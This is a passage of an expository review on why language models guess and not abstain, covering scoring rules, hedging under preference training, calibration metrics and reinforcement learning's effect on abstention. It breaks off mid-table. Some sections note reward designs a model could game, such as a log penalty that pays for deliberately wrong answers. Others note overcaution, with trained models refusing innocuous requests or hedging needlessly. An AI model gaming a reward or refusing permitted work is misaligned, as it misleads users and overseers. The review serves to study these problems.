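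OpenAI released GPT-5-mini anyway, so accuracy scores evidently don't dictate what developers do. Ravikumar considers such cases the strongest objection to his call for new scoring, because several companies have trained their models for honesty and made them abstain more appropriately, without any change to the main benchmarks. He replies that this training works when a model can detect its own uncertainty, and conjectures that it fails when the model is confident in a wrong answer. He says he would change his mind if a model achieved an error rate below 10 per cent on a suitable test of abstention without any change to scoring. Until someone runs that test, the evidence supports the weaker premise that accuracy scores push models toward guessing but developers can counteract that pressure.

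### Telling models the rules

Many students guess in an exam with no penalty for errors but leave blanks when the penalty is heavy. If models guess for the same reason, stating a different scoring rule in the prompt should change their behaviour. Kalai and colleagues, who call a question with a stated rule "open rubric", tested this on four frontier models using SimpleQA. They told the models how much credit abstaining would earn, in amounts equivalent to error penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9.

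They also wanted to know whether stating the rule would make developers more willing to adopt a method that reduces hallucinations. In the method they chose, a model answers each question twice and then judges whether its answers agree. If they don't, it abstains. When the stated penalty was zero, so that abstaining made no sense, the model picked the better of its two answers instead. The mean scores were as follows:

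| Model | No rule stated, accuracy | With check | Rule stated, no penalty | With check | Rule stated, penalty 1 | With check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy when no rule was stated, which gives developers a reason not to use it, but it raised every score when a rule was stated.

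The models generally abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough. Without the check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by abstaining from every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75 per cent of a model's attempted answers were right.

Training can evidently produce a model that holds back without any mention of a penalty. In tests by Kalai and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 declined about a third of the questions when the prompt stated no scoring rule, getting 37 per cent right and about 30 per cent wrong. It got 46 per cent right when told to guess. The other three models declined fewer than a tenth of the questions by default. These results suggest that Kalai and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the prevalence of accuracy scoring keeps models "always in exam mode".

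Other experiments found even less response to stated penalties. Mohamadi and colleagues tested 11 frontier models on maths, medical and science questions with penalties of up to 100. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1 per cent of questions while getting more than 10 per cent wrong. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, also asked models how confident they were. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini reported 67 per cent confidence on average. It still answered most questions, although even a penalty of 10 justifies answering only above 91 per cent confidence. Telling models to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

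Mohamadi and colleagues infer that a prompt can't undo a habit that training has rewarded thousands of times. That is plausible, but their experiment used models that were already trained, so it can't show where the habit came from. The results may differ from those on SimpleQA partly because the tasks differ. A model may be better at detecting that it lacks an obscure date than that it has made a mistake in a long calculation.

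Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found that the wording of a prompt can matter far more than the stakes it describes. He tested 12 versions of small open models on factual questions with a stated threshold of 75 per cent. On average they abstained on 20 per cent of the questions. When he added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", that rose to 91 per cent. But with the line in place, raising the threshold from 50 to 90 per cent lowered abstention by less than one percentage point, when it should have raised it. Most of these models seem to have needed a cue that abstaining was acceptable, and once they had it they abstained on nearly every question. A high abstention rate is therefore not evidence that a model has weighed the consequences of an error. The result also suggests that the habit of answering may be quite weak in small models,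 since one added sentence reversed it.

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) raises the more basic objection that a language model can't detect when its output has no basis in fact, so rewarding abstention can't teach it when to abstain. The threshold does require a usable estimate of p, and no scoring rule supplies one. But models have at least some of this information. In the SimpleQA experiment, abstaining when two answers disagreed raised every model's score. Wang and colleagues applied the threshold themselves, using the models' stated confidence, and improved the scores of all ten models they tested on Humanity's Last Exam. Scores still stayed below zero at high penalties, which suggests that the stated confidence was too high.

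Such estimates can also fail when the questions change. Moon adjusted models' self-assessments using one set of trivia questions, then applied a 75 per cent threshold to a different set. This did worse than abstaining from every question.

### From unknown facts to unclear requests

One of Kalai and colleagues' examples falls between ignorance and ambiguity. They asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT said that the letters can mean different things in different contexts, and then offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", which it had made up. It could have asked about the context instead. Kalai and colleagues count requesting more context as a form of abstention and observe that right-or-wrong grading gives it no credit.

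Their formal analysis does not cover ambiguity, however. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an earlier version of the work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about cellphones. They say such cases don't fit their definition of an error, which depends only on the prompt and the response. They list asking questions as one way to signal uncertainty, but their scoring model includes only correct answers, errors and "I don't know".

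Some evidence suggests the habit could spread. Ravikumar cites work by Yin and colleagues in which reinforcement learning on maths problems made models more likely to call unavailable tools, even though the training involved no tools. He interprets this as a policy of always answering, carried over to a new kind of task. But the models in that case lacked a tool, which the user can't necessarily supply. A model could also learn a narrower, reasonable lesson from benchmarks, that clear questions don't need clarification, and still ask when a request is unclear.

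Even a model that followed the threshold perfectly for unknown facts could commit too early on an ambiguous request if it considered only one reading, as with *The Jungle Book*. In the invented example, a model that considers only the likelier reading will put its chance of being right at 90 per cent instead of 54. A penalty of 3 will not deter it, because at the moment of answering a penalty deters a model only if its own estimate is below the threshold. It will therefore answer, with an expected score of −0.84.

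A scoring rule that rewarded asking would have to cover more than the model's first reply. It would need a real or simulated user to answer the model's question, a penalty for taking up the user's time, and enough clear requests that a model would lose points for asking needlessly. Ravikumar limits his proposed reforms to single, discrete answers and leaves scoring across several turns as an open problem.

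## Preference training, calibration and hedged wording

Preference training scores a reply by whether a human rater preferred it to another reply, so wording affects the score as well as content. A program that checks answers against a key would give "Holloway" and "I think it was Holloway" the same score, but a rater may prefer one to the other. If raters prefer confident replies, training can make a model sound more confident without changing what it knows.

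### From a rater's choice to a model's manner

Suppose a rater compares two replies that give the same answer, one of them plain and the other hedged with a word such as "probably", and picks the plain one. Developers fit a reward model to many such choices. The usual method, which Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) describe in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, minimises

−log σ(R(chosen) − R(rejected)),

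where R is a reply's score and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the gap between two scores into the probability that a rater picks the first reply. The formula contains no information about why the rater chose. If hedged replies lose slightly more often than they win, the reward model learns to deduct points for hedging. The language model then learns to hedge less.

The last step can turn raters' slight preference for plain wording into a strong tendency in the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that raters pick the plain reply over the hedged one 55 times in 100. The corresponding score gap is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. Developers usually add a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the model's starting behaviour. At the best trade-off between score and penalty, training multiplies the odds of plain wording by e^(gap/β). If β is 0.1, that factor is about 7.4, and a model that used to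 hedge half its replies will hedge only about 12 per cent.

*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) argues that confident fabrication is a structural consequence of preference training. It presents no new data, and its argument depends on the assumption that raters penalise admissions of uncertainty.

### What raters and reward models favour

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for this bias in the preference datasets behind an open reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02 per cent of rejected texts and 4.47 per cent of chosen ones, and in direct comparisons hedged texts won 9 per cent less often than plain ones. Emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain" were also slightly more common in rejected texts, so the raters seem to have disliked expressions of doubt rather than liked emphasis.

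However, a plain statement already sounds confident. In another of their experiments, 25 people saw a trivia question and only the opening words of an AI system's answer, then chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. They relied on the AI system nearly 90 per cent of the time when the opening was plain or emphatic, and looked the answer up about 90 per cent of the time when it was hedged.

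The differences in the preference data are small, and they don't show that raters disliked the hedging itself. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine models from 2023 to mark how certain they were, the emphatic answers were right 53 per cent of the time and the hedged ones 32 per cent. A rater who cared only about accuracy would therefore also have rejected hedged answers more often.

The gap was much larger in the reward model's scores. For answers about capital cities, plain statements averaged 4.03 points, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Zhou and colleagues also compared three related GPT-3 models. The base and supervised fine-tuned models used more hedges than emphatic phrases, while the preference-trained model used more emphatic phrases than hedges.

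Later work has confirmed the reward-model result with better controls. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including the one that Zhou and colleagues had used. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of an answer and left the answer unchanged. All five models scored hedged wrong answers below unhedged wrong ones, when a good reward model should do the reverse. The models' accuracy in picking right answers over wrong ones also fell by an average of 22.6 per cent when the right answer was hedged.

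Fein and colleagues reduced the bias by finding the direction in each reward model's internal activity that separates hedged from plain answers, and subtracting it. Average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1 per cent. Developers can therefore keep preference training and remove much of its penalty on hedging, although Fein and colleagues did not train a language model with the corrected scores.

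Raters may favour confident answers even when they are trying to judge accuracy. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work by Hosking and colleagues showing that people are less likely to notice factual errors in more assertive text.

Leng and colleagues tested stated confidence instead of hedges. They took good and bad replies from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, and attached a random confidence score to each, from 7 to 10 for high confidence or 0 to 3 for low. When two copies of the same reply differed only in this score, the reward models consistently rated the high-confidence copy above the low-confidence one, whether the reply was good or bad.

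Reward models probably did not learn this directly from raters, because preference datasets rarely contain confidence scores, as Leng and colleagues point out. The models may have extended a general link between confident wording and quality. Some may also favour certain numbers, so Fein and colleagues repeated the test with the words "low", "medium" and "high". The correlation between the favoured word and the correctness of the answer ranged from about zero to 0.35. The better reward models' preferences therefore depend partly on correctness, which weakens the earlier finding but does not overturn it.

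### How researchers measure calibration

Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) measured it on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. When GPT-4 gave its chosen option a probability of about 0.96, it was right 93 per cent of the time, while GPT-3.5 was right only 55 per cent of the time at a similar probability. A calibration plot shows how often a model is right at each level of confidence, and a perfectly calibrated model's points fall on the diagonal.

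Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the plot to one number. Researchers sort N answers into bins by confidence, find the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b. Suppose a model gives 100 answers. It is 90 per cent confident in 60 of them and gets 45 right, which is 75 per cent. It is 60 per cent confident in the other 40 and gets 26 right, which is 65 per cent. The gaps are 0.15 and 0.05, so

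ECE = 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

A model can have a low ECE even when its confidence is not useful. This model got 71 answers right in all, so its ECE would be zero if it gave 71 per cent confidence every time, but a user could not tell from that which answers to check. Researchers therefore often also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUROC is 0.5 when confidence carries no information and 1 when every right answer has a higher confidence than every wrong one.

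Another common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and always claiming 50 per cent gives 0.25. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) shows how much the two measures can differ. On one set of humour ratings, GPT-5-mini's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.329. A statistical correction reduced the ECE to 0.031 but the Brier score only from 0.337 to 0.235, so the corrected confidence was hardly more informative than a constant 50 per cent.

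### Calibration before and after post-training

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made the effect of post-training (all training after pretraining) on calibration widely known. It plots the model's calibration before and after post-training on part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The probabilities that the pretrained model gave to options A to D generally matched how often those options were right, but they matched much less well after post-training. The comparison covers one model and doesn't separate the stages of post-training, so it can't show that training on raters' preferences caused the decline.

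Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found the same pattern in six open models. They also tested the post-trained models with and without the chat format, which marks some text as the user's and some as the assistant's. These are the ECE values on MMLU:

| Model | Base | Post-trained, no chat format | Post-trained, chat format |
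|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Post-training made every model more accurate but worse calibrated. Most of the calibration error came from the training, and a little came from the chat format.

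Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, offer an explanation of why calibration can depend on the training objective. Suppose a base model gives 70 per cent probability to answers that are right 60 per cent of the time. Lowering that probability would improve its predictions of text, so pretraining tends to correct the error wherever the model can easily learn the correction. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of objective. Training for reward uses a different kind, which doesn't guarantee calibration.

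To measure calibration on open questions, researchers sampled 50 answers to each, grouped them by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models were well calibrated when they answered directly. In one family built on Mistral 7B, the version with only supervised fine-tuning stayed fairly well calibrated, while the version that also went through direct preference optimisation was badly calibrated. Base models that reasoned step by step through maths problems were also miscalibrated, but underconfident.

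Evidence conflicts on whether supervised fine-tuning harms calibration. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) found that it caused most of the harm and that preference training added little. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found that it can repair calibration, reducing the ECE of a small post-trained Qwen3 model to 0.034. The training data may explain the difference. The first study used Alpaca, which contains answers written by another model, while the second used the model's own correct answers for its open questions. Training on another model's unhedged statements could teach a model to sound sure of facts it doesn't know. If so, the content of the training examples matters more than which training stage comes last.

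The best evidence that the reward itself affects calibration comes from Leng and colleagues, who changed the reward model and kept the rest of the training the same. They retrained a reward model to favour high stated confidence on good replies and low stated confidence on bad ones. Language models trained with it were better calibrated than those trained on the same prompts with the original. For Llama 3 8B on grade-school maths, expected calibration error was 6.44 percentage points lower than after ordinary preference training, and accuracy was 2.73 points higher. This shows that a biased reward model can make a language model overstate its confidence, but it doesn't show that the bias makes a model settle on one reading of an ambiguous request.

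### Probabilities, percentages and words

A model's confidence can mean the probability it gives to a token, the percentage it writes when asked, or the wording of its answer. These measures can differ. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models a question with a proposed answer and measured confidence in several ways. For the base version of Gemma 3 27B, the expected calibration error was 0.04 when they used the probability of the word "true", 0.52 when the model wrote a percentage, and 0.34 when it chose from a scale running from "very low" to "very high". A base model can therefore have well-calibrated probabilities and still be very bad at stating them.

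In all six cases, the post-trained chat models' written percentages were worse calibrated than the probability they assigned to "true". Tian and colleagues had earlier found that stated confidence was the better guide in such models. The results may differ because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about all four options for each question. A model that rates any proposed answer highly will do badly when three of the four are wrong.

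The same models' stated confidence in an answer was also higher when the chat format presented it as the model's own rather than the user's. The average difference was 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the measure.

A model's wording can hide its confidence even when that confidence is well calibrated. In DeVilling's example, a model is 70 per cent confident in each of 50 answers and gets 35 right, which is perfect calibration. If it words every answer as "The answer is X", the user has no sign that 15 are wrong. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) reports that fine-tuning can make a model's hedges match its uncertainty more closely, although some answers still sounded too certain.

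### Hedging while committing to one reading

Counting hedges can't show whether a model has kept several readings of a question open. If someone asks who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*, "It was probably Scarlett Johansson" is hedged but covers only the 2016 film, while "Sterling Holloway in 1967 and Scarlett Johansson in 2016" covers both readings without a hedge. The "probably" might reflect doubt about which film the person meant, doubt about the cast, or just a habit of speech.

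Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, tested how hedging changes when a question is missing a detail. They wrote 142 factual questions, each with and without the person or thing it was about. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Five open models asked for clarification or declined on about a third of the incomplete questions and answered the rest. 52 per cent of those answers were wrong, compared with 39 per cent for the complete questions.

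The models hedged 27.3 per cent of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3 per cent of their wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Across all answers, right and wrong, hedging rose from roughly 14 per cent on complete questions to 22 per cent on incomplete ones (calculated from the reported figures), so the wording was somewhat sensitive to the missing detail. But hedging had an AUROC of only 0.56 for telling right answers from wrong ones. Just 5.7 per cent of the answers to incomplete questions stated an assumption or noted that something was missing, which is a more direct sign of how the models handled the gap.

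The instruction to answer "accurately and concisely" may have discouraged caveats, and some of the shortened questions still pointed strongly to one answer. Even so, three-quarters of all wrong answers contained no hedge, which suggests that the tendency not to hedge that Zhou and colleagues found in 2023 persists in newer models.

### When training produces too much hedging

Preference training can also have the opposite effect and make models too cautious. OpenAI's GPT-4 report warned that after this training, models may end up "refusing innocuous requests or excessively hedging". The report attributes such problems partly to incomplete instructions for the people who labelled the data. A rater who has learned to look for danger may reward unnecessary caution.

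Many developers now use language models as judges in place of human raters, and the models' preferences can differ from the raters'. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026) reworded 96 descriptions of images without changing their claims. For example, they changed "there is" to "there appears to be" and began some descriptions with phrases such as "Based on the visual information in the image". All three judges gave the reworded versions higher scores, with GPT-5.5's average rising from 2.13 to 2.29. Because the researchers added hedges and formal openings together, the experiment doesn't show how much the hedges contributed.

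They also found that, in a large set of preferences labelled by such judges, the preferred descriptions contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones. After direct preference optimisation on these pairs, an image-describing model used 2.3 times as many hedges as before. The same mechanism can remove hedges when judges prefer descriptions without them. The added hedges also make the model sound less certain without making it more open to other possibilities, since "there appears to be a dog" makes the same claim as "there is a dog".

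Needless hedges can lead users to reject correct answers. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), hedges placed only on a system's wrong answers cut people's acceptance of those answers from 59 to 34 per cent, with no reliable effect on right ones. When the system placed hedges according to its own uncertainty, it sometimes hedged right answers, and acceptance of those fell from 87 to 49 per cent. None of the overall differences with these self-placed hedges was statistically reliable, but the pattern suggests why a rater might reasonably dislike a hedge on a correct answer.

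### Rewards that score confidence

Developers can also reward accurate confidence directly. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give an answer and a confidence q, and used the reward

correct − (q − correct)²,

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier penalty. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward works out as

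p² − (q − p)².

For any answer, the model gets the highest average reward by stating its true chance of being right, because that makes the second term zero. The average reward is then p², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. A guess with a 30 per cent chance of being right scores 0.09 on average if the model states 30 per cent, and −0.27 if it states 90 per cent.

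Some penalties for bad confidence can reward a model for answering wrongly on purpose. With a logarithmic penalty, a model that gives its best answer and honestly reports 50 per cent confidence has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. It would get a higher reward, 0, by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. Damani and colleagues prove that the Brier penalty avoids this problem because it is bounded.

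They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of the relevant paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third. The new reward produced nearly the same accuracy as an ordinary right-or-wrong reward, 62.1 against 63.0 per cent, but reduced ECE from 0.37 to 0.03. On six other datasets, the average ECE was 0.40 for the base model, 0.46 after training with the ordinary reward and 0.21 after training with the new one.

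The new reward caused most of this improvement. Prompting the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty reduced its HotpotQA error only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the model trained with the new reward had an error of 0.09 even without that analysis. However, its error on unfamiliar questions was still large, at 0.21, and it sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

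An honest guess never has a negative expected reward under this scheme, so the scheme gives the model no incentive to abstain. When the relevant paragraphs are missing, the model learns to answer with low confidence rather than ask for them. This is better for the user than a confident guess, but the model still answers without the missing fact.

In the earlier invented request with two readings, answering the more likely reading was right 54 per cent of the time. A model that ignores the other reading and states 90 per cent confidence would score 0.16 on average, and stating 54 per cent would raise that to 0.29. Enough training on such requests could therefore lower the model's confidence even if it never learned to notice the second reading. Asking first would raise the expected reward to 0.81, before any penalty for asking, but this reward, like other one-turn scores, gives no credit for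 a question.

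## Reinforcement learning on checkable answers and the loss of abstention

A model never gains by abstaining under the usual reward for checkable answers. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) tested whether this makes models abstain less. They gave four open models a set of maths problems, deliberately made unanswerable, before and after training with this reward.

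### Training on solvable problems

Song, Shi and Zhao trained models on about 40,000 competition problems with known answers. The models had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), which is small by current standards.

For the test, the researchers had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite competition problems so that they could no longer be answered. It could delete a necessary fact, make it vague, add an impossible condition, ask about something the problem never mentions, or remove the question. In one original problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers starting from 1 on a blackboard, then erases one. The rest average 35 7/17, so the erased number is 7. The rewritten version doesn't say where the numbers start, so 7, 21 and 37 all fit. A model that had been through the usual training assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

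The prompts included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer, but training still made all four models abstain less on all three tests. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's abstention rate on UMWP, a set of unanswerable maths word problems, fell from 30% to 8%. Nine of the twelve abstention rates were 2% or lower after training. The loss extended beyond maths to SelfAware, which asks factual questions that nobody can answer, such as where all the aliens are.

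### Replacing a tenth of the problems

Song, Shi and Zhao then repeated the training with 10 per cent of the problems replaced by unanswerable ones. On those, "I don't know" earned 1 and any other reply earned 0. The table compares the results of ordinary training with those of the mixed training:

| Model | Abstention, UMWP | Abstention, SelfAware | Accuracy, grade-school maths | Accuracy, 2023 competition |
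|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.01 → 0.81 | 0.01 → 0.94 | 0.90 → 0.88 | 0.55 → 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.08 → 0.85 | 0.09 → 0.99 | 0.90 → 0.85 | 0.57 → 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.00 → 0.79 | 0.01 → 0.70 | 0.83 → 0.79 | 0.15 → 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.00 → 0.04 | 0.16 → 0.35 | 0.80 → 0.80 | 0.57 → 0.47 |

The competition test has only 40 problems, so the largest drop in accuracy on it is about four problems. On three other maths tests, no model's accuracy fell by more than four percentage points. The drop grew with the share of unanswerable problems in the training set. When they made up half of the set, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy was about 0.45, compared with 0.55 when there were none.

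The smallest model's abstention rate barely recovered when 10 per cent of the training problems were unanswerable, but it averaged about 0.9 when 30 per cent were. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen replies that a model sometimes produces. If the small model almost never produced "I don't know" on an unanswerable problem, it would rarely have been rewarded for it, and a larger share of such problems would have given it more chances.

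### Abstention at each stage of training

Kirichenko and colleagues tested abstention more broadly, using a benchmark that combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including questions with false premises, questions about the future and medical cases without the patient's details. They made three of the datasets by deleting everything before the final question in maths and science problems. Their main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains.

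In the smaller version of Tülu 3, average abstention recall was 0.44 for the base model, 0.43 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.53 after preference training and 0.51 after reinforcement learning on checkable answers. In the larger version, the figures were 0.49, 0.57, 0.67 and 0.66. Reinforcement learning lowered recall by only 0.01 to 0.02, far less than in the experiments by Song, Shi and Zhao. The difference may come from the tests or from the training, since Tülu's reinforcement learning followed extensive post-training and also rewarded the model for following instructions that a program could check.

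Preference training raised average abstention in both versions, which counts against the view that rewarding what raters like always discourages models from expressing doubt. But part of the gain may come from practice on similar questions, since Tülu's training data include examples from CoCoNot, a dataset that also supplies some of the benchmark's questions.

The pattern was different for questions whose context leaves out a necessary fact. Post-training made Tülu worse at abstaining on these, and the sharpest fall came during supervised fine-tuning, before training used any reward. This fits Kirichenko and colleagues' suspicion that the example conversations contain few such requests. Reward therefore can't fully explain the loss of abstention on questions with this kind of ambiguity, such as the prednisone question.

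Kirichenko and colleagues found much larger losses in two reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Average recall was 0.46 for DeepSeek R1 Distill, compared with 0.66 for the Llama model it was made from, and 0.43 for s1.1, compared with 0.71 for the original Qwen model. The average drop, reported as 24 per cent, is 24 percentage points, or roughly a third of the original rate. Both reasoning models became more accurate on answerable questions. They also became worse at abstaining on maths and science problems, the subjects that reasoning training emphasises, and giving them more room to reason generally didn't help.

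However, these two models learned by imitating reasoning that other models had written, so reward affected them only indirectly. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 itself in *Abstain-R1*. DeepSeek trained R1 by reinforcement learning from the same base model as its general assistant, DeepSeek-V3. R1 was at least as accurate as V3 on answerable questions in the two tests that measured this, but it abstained less often on unanswerable ones in all three tests (52 per cent against V3's 58, 9 against 31, and 64 against 72). The two models' training also differed in other ways, so these results support the claim that the reward reduced abstention but do not prove it.

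### Lost ability or lost habit

The 10 per cent experiment is better evidence about cause than a comparison of finished models because it changed what the training rewarded. It added unanswerable problems to the mix, and in reinforcement learning a new problem changes a model's behaviour only through the replies that earn a reward. Ordinary training had lowered abstention and this change raised it, so reward was very probably a cause of the loss of abstention in these models.

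It's less clear that the ability to recognise an unanswerable problem survived ordinary training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 30% of the UMWP problems before the mixed training and 85% after it, so the training must have done more than undo a loss, and could have taught the model something new. But the two models that were already assistants reached their highest abstention rates within about 50 training steps, which is a hint that the ability was already there.

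Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, tested directly whether five reasoning models could abstain. They gave the models unanswerable problems from the same collection and told them not to add assumptions and to say "I don't know" if information was missing. The models abstained on only 17 to 54 per cent of the problems. Otherwise, they either invented the missing information or kept reasoning until they reached the length limit.

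The researchers then interrupted the reasoning at various points and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases where a model would have run out of tokens, it abstained at one of these points. Repeated interruptions give a model many chances to say "I don't know" by luck, so the researchers also asked it to explain why the problem had no answer, and the explanations were often right. But that request reveals that something is wrong with the problem, so the result is less impressive than it sounds.

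They also have evidence that doesn't depend on such hints. They trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal activity whether the problem it was working on was solvable, and by the end of the reasoning the classifier's accuracy was above 80 per cent for most of the models. They then used the classifier to decide when to steer a model toward abstaining. On the unanswerable competition problems, this raised abstention in one 7-billion-parameter model from 21 to 74 per cent, and the share with a correct explanation from 19 to 62 per cent. Accuracy on the solvable versions fell only from 69.7 to 67.3 per cent. The classifier was trained on labelled examples, but its only input on a new problem was the model's internal activity. At least some of the missing abstention therefore occurred because the model didn't use information already present in that activity.

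A prompting experiment supports the same conclusion for a model without reasoning training. When Liang, Zhai and Kang put five worked examples in the prompt, one of them unanswerable, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model abstained on 59 per cent of unanswerable questions, up from 9 per cent. It correctly explained the problem in 44 per cent of cases, up from less than 1 per cent. Five examples are unlikely to have taught the model how to find a missing fact, so it probably already had that ability.

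### Judgement or a stock phrase

A model could also raise its abstention rate by saying "I don't know" whenever a question looks difficult or unfamiliar. Song, Shi and Zhao don't report how often their models gave this answer to solvable problems. It can't have been very common in grade-school maths, where the models trained on the mix still got 79 to 88 per cent right. On the hardest tests they solved only about a fifth of the problems, so they could have abstained on many of the rest. The SelfAware results are even less informative. The researchers used only the unanswerable questions from that collection, so a model that had learned to say "I don't know" to anything outside maths would have scored 100 per cent.

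Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, provide a better test. They trained two small models on medical entrance-exam questions with four options, and added "I don't know" as a fifth. A right answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1. The questions stayed the same while the researchers varied the reward r for abstaining. By the reasoning behind the scoring threshold, a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above (1 + r)/2. The results, in per cent, were:

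| Reward for abstaining | Break-even chance | Qwen-3-4B: right / wrong / abstained | Granite-3.3-2B: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7 |
| 0 | 50 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16 | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78 |
| 0.3 | 65 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41 | 0 / 0 / 100 |

At an abstention reward of −0.5, the break-even chance of answering correctly is the same as that of a random guess among four options, and neither model abstained. As the reward rose, Qwen abstained more, and it did so selectively. When it skipped 41 per cent of the questions, 82 per cent of its remaining answers were right, compared with about 61 per cent had it skipped questions at random. Correct answers fell from 60.6 to 48.0 per cent of all questions, while wrong answers fell by 29 percentage points.

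Granite abstained on every question, which was a sensible policy for a weak model under this reward. Abstaining scored 0.3 per question, whereas answering everything with the untrained model's 47 per cent accuracy would have scored about −0.06. A reward for abstaining therefore needs to suit the model's ability and how well it can identify its own mistakes. Only the large changes in the table are meaningful, because the test set of about 100 questions was too small for differences of a few points to matter.

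The method failed on open-ended maths. Granite almost never said "I don't know" to these problems before training with a reward of −0.25, and never did afterwards. Jha and colleagues attribute this to a lack of exploration, which may also have limited the smallest model in the earlier study. They addressed it with supervised fine-tuning in which "I don't know" replaced the correct answer to a randomly chosen 30 per cent of the problems. After further reinforcement learning, Granite abstained on 39 per cent of problems, got 35 per cent right and 26 per cent wrong.

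They present this as a success because the untrained model got 54 per cent wrong and 46 per cent right. A fairer comparison is the model trained by reinforcement learning alone, which got 66 per cent right and 34 per cent wrong. Compared with that model, the version that abstained got 31 points fewer right and only 8 points fewer wrong, and the answers it did give were less reliable. Training on examples that attach "I don't know" to random problems seems to have taught the model to use the phrase, but not when to use it.

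### Rewarding the reason

Liang, Zhai and Kang tried to prevent this by making most of the reward for abstaining depend on explaining what is missing. In one of their problems, cos(arctan x) = x and the model must find x² + y, but y is never defined. The model earns 0.3 for replying "I don't know" and another 0.7 if it also identifies the missing y. On an answerable problem, it earns 1 for a right answer and loses 1 for abstaining.

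They started from the same 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, first fine-tuned it on 4,600 examples and then applied the reward, with about 30 per cent unanswerable problems. They also trained versions with one element of the method removed. The figures are percentages of answerable or unanswerable questions:

| Version | Answerable: right | Answerable: abstained | Unanswerable: abstained | Unanswerable: correct explanation |
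|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.8 | 18.8 | 9.4 | 0.6 |
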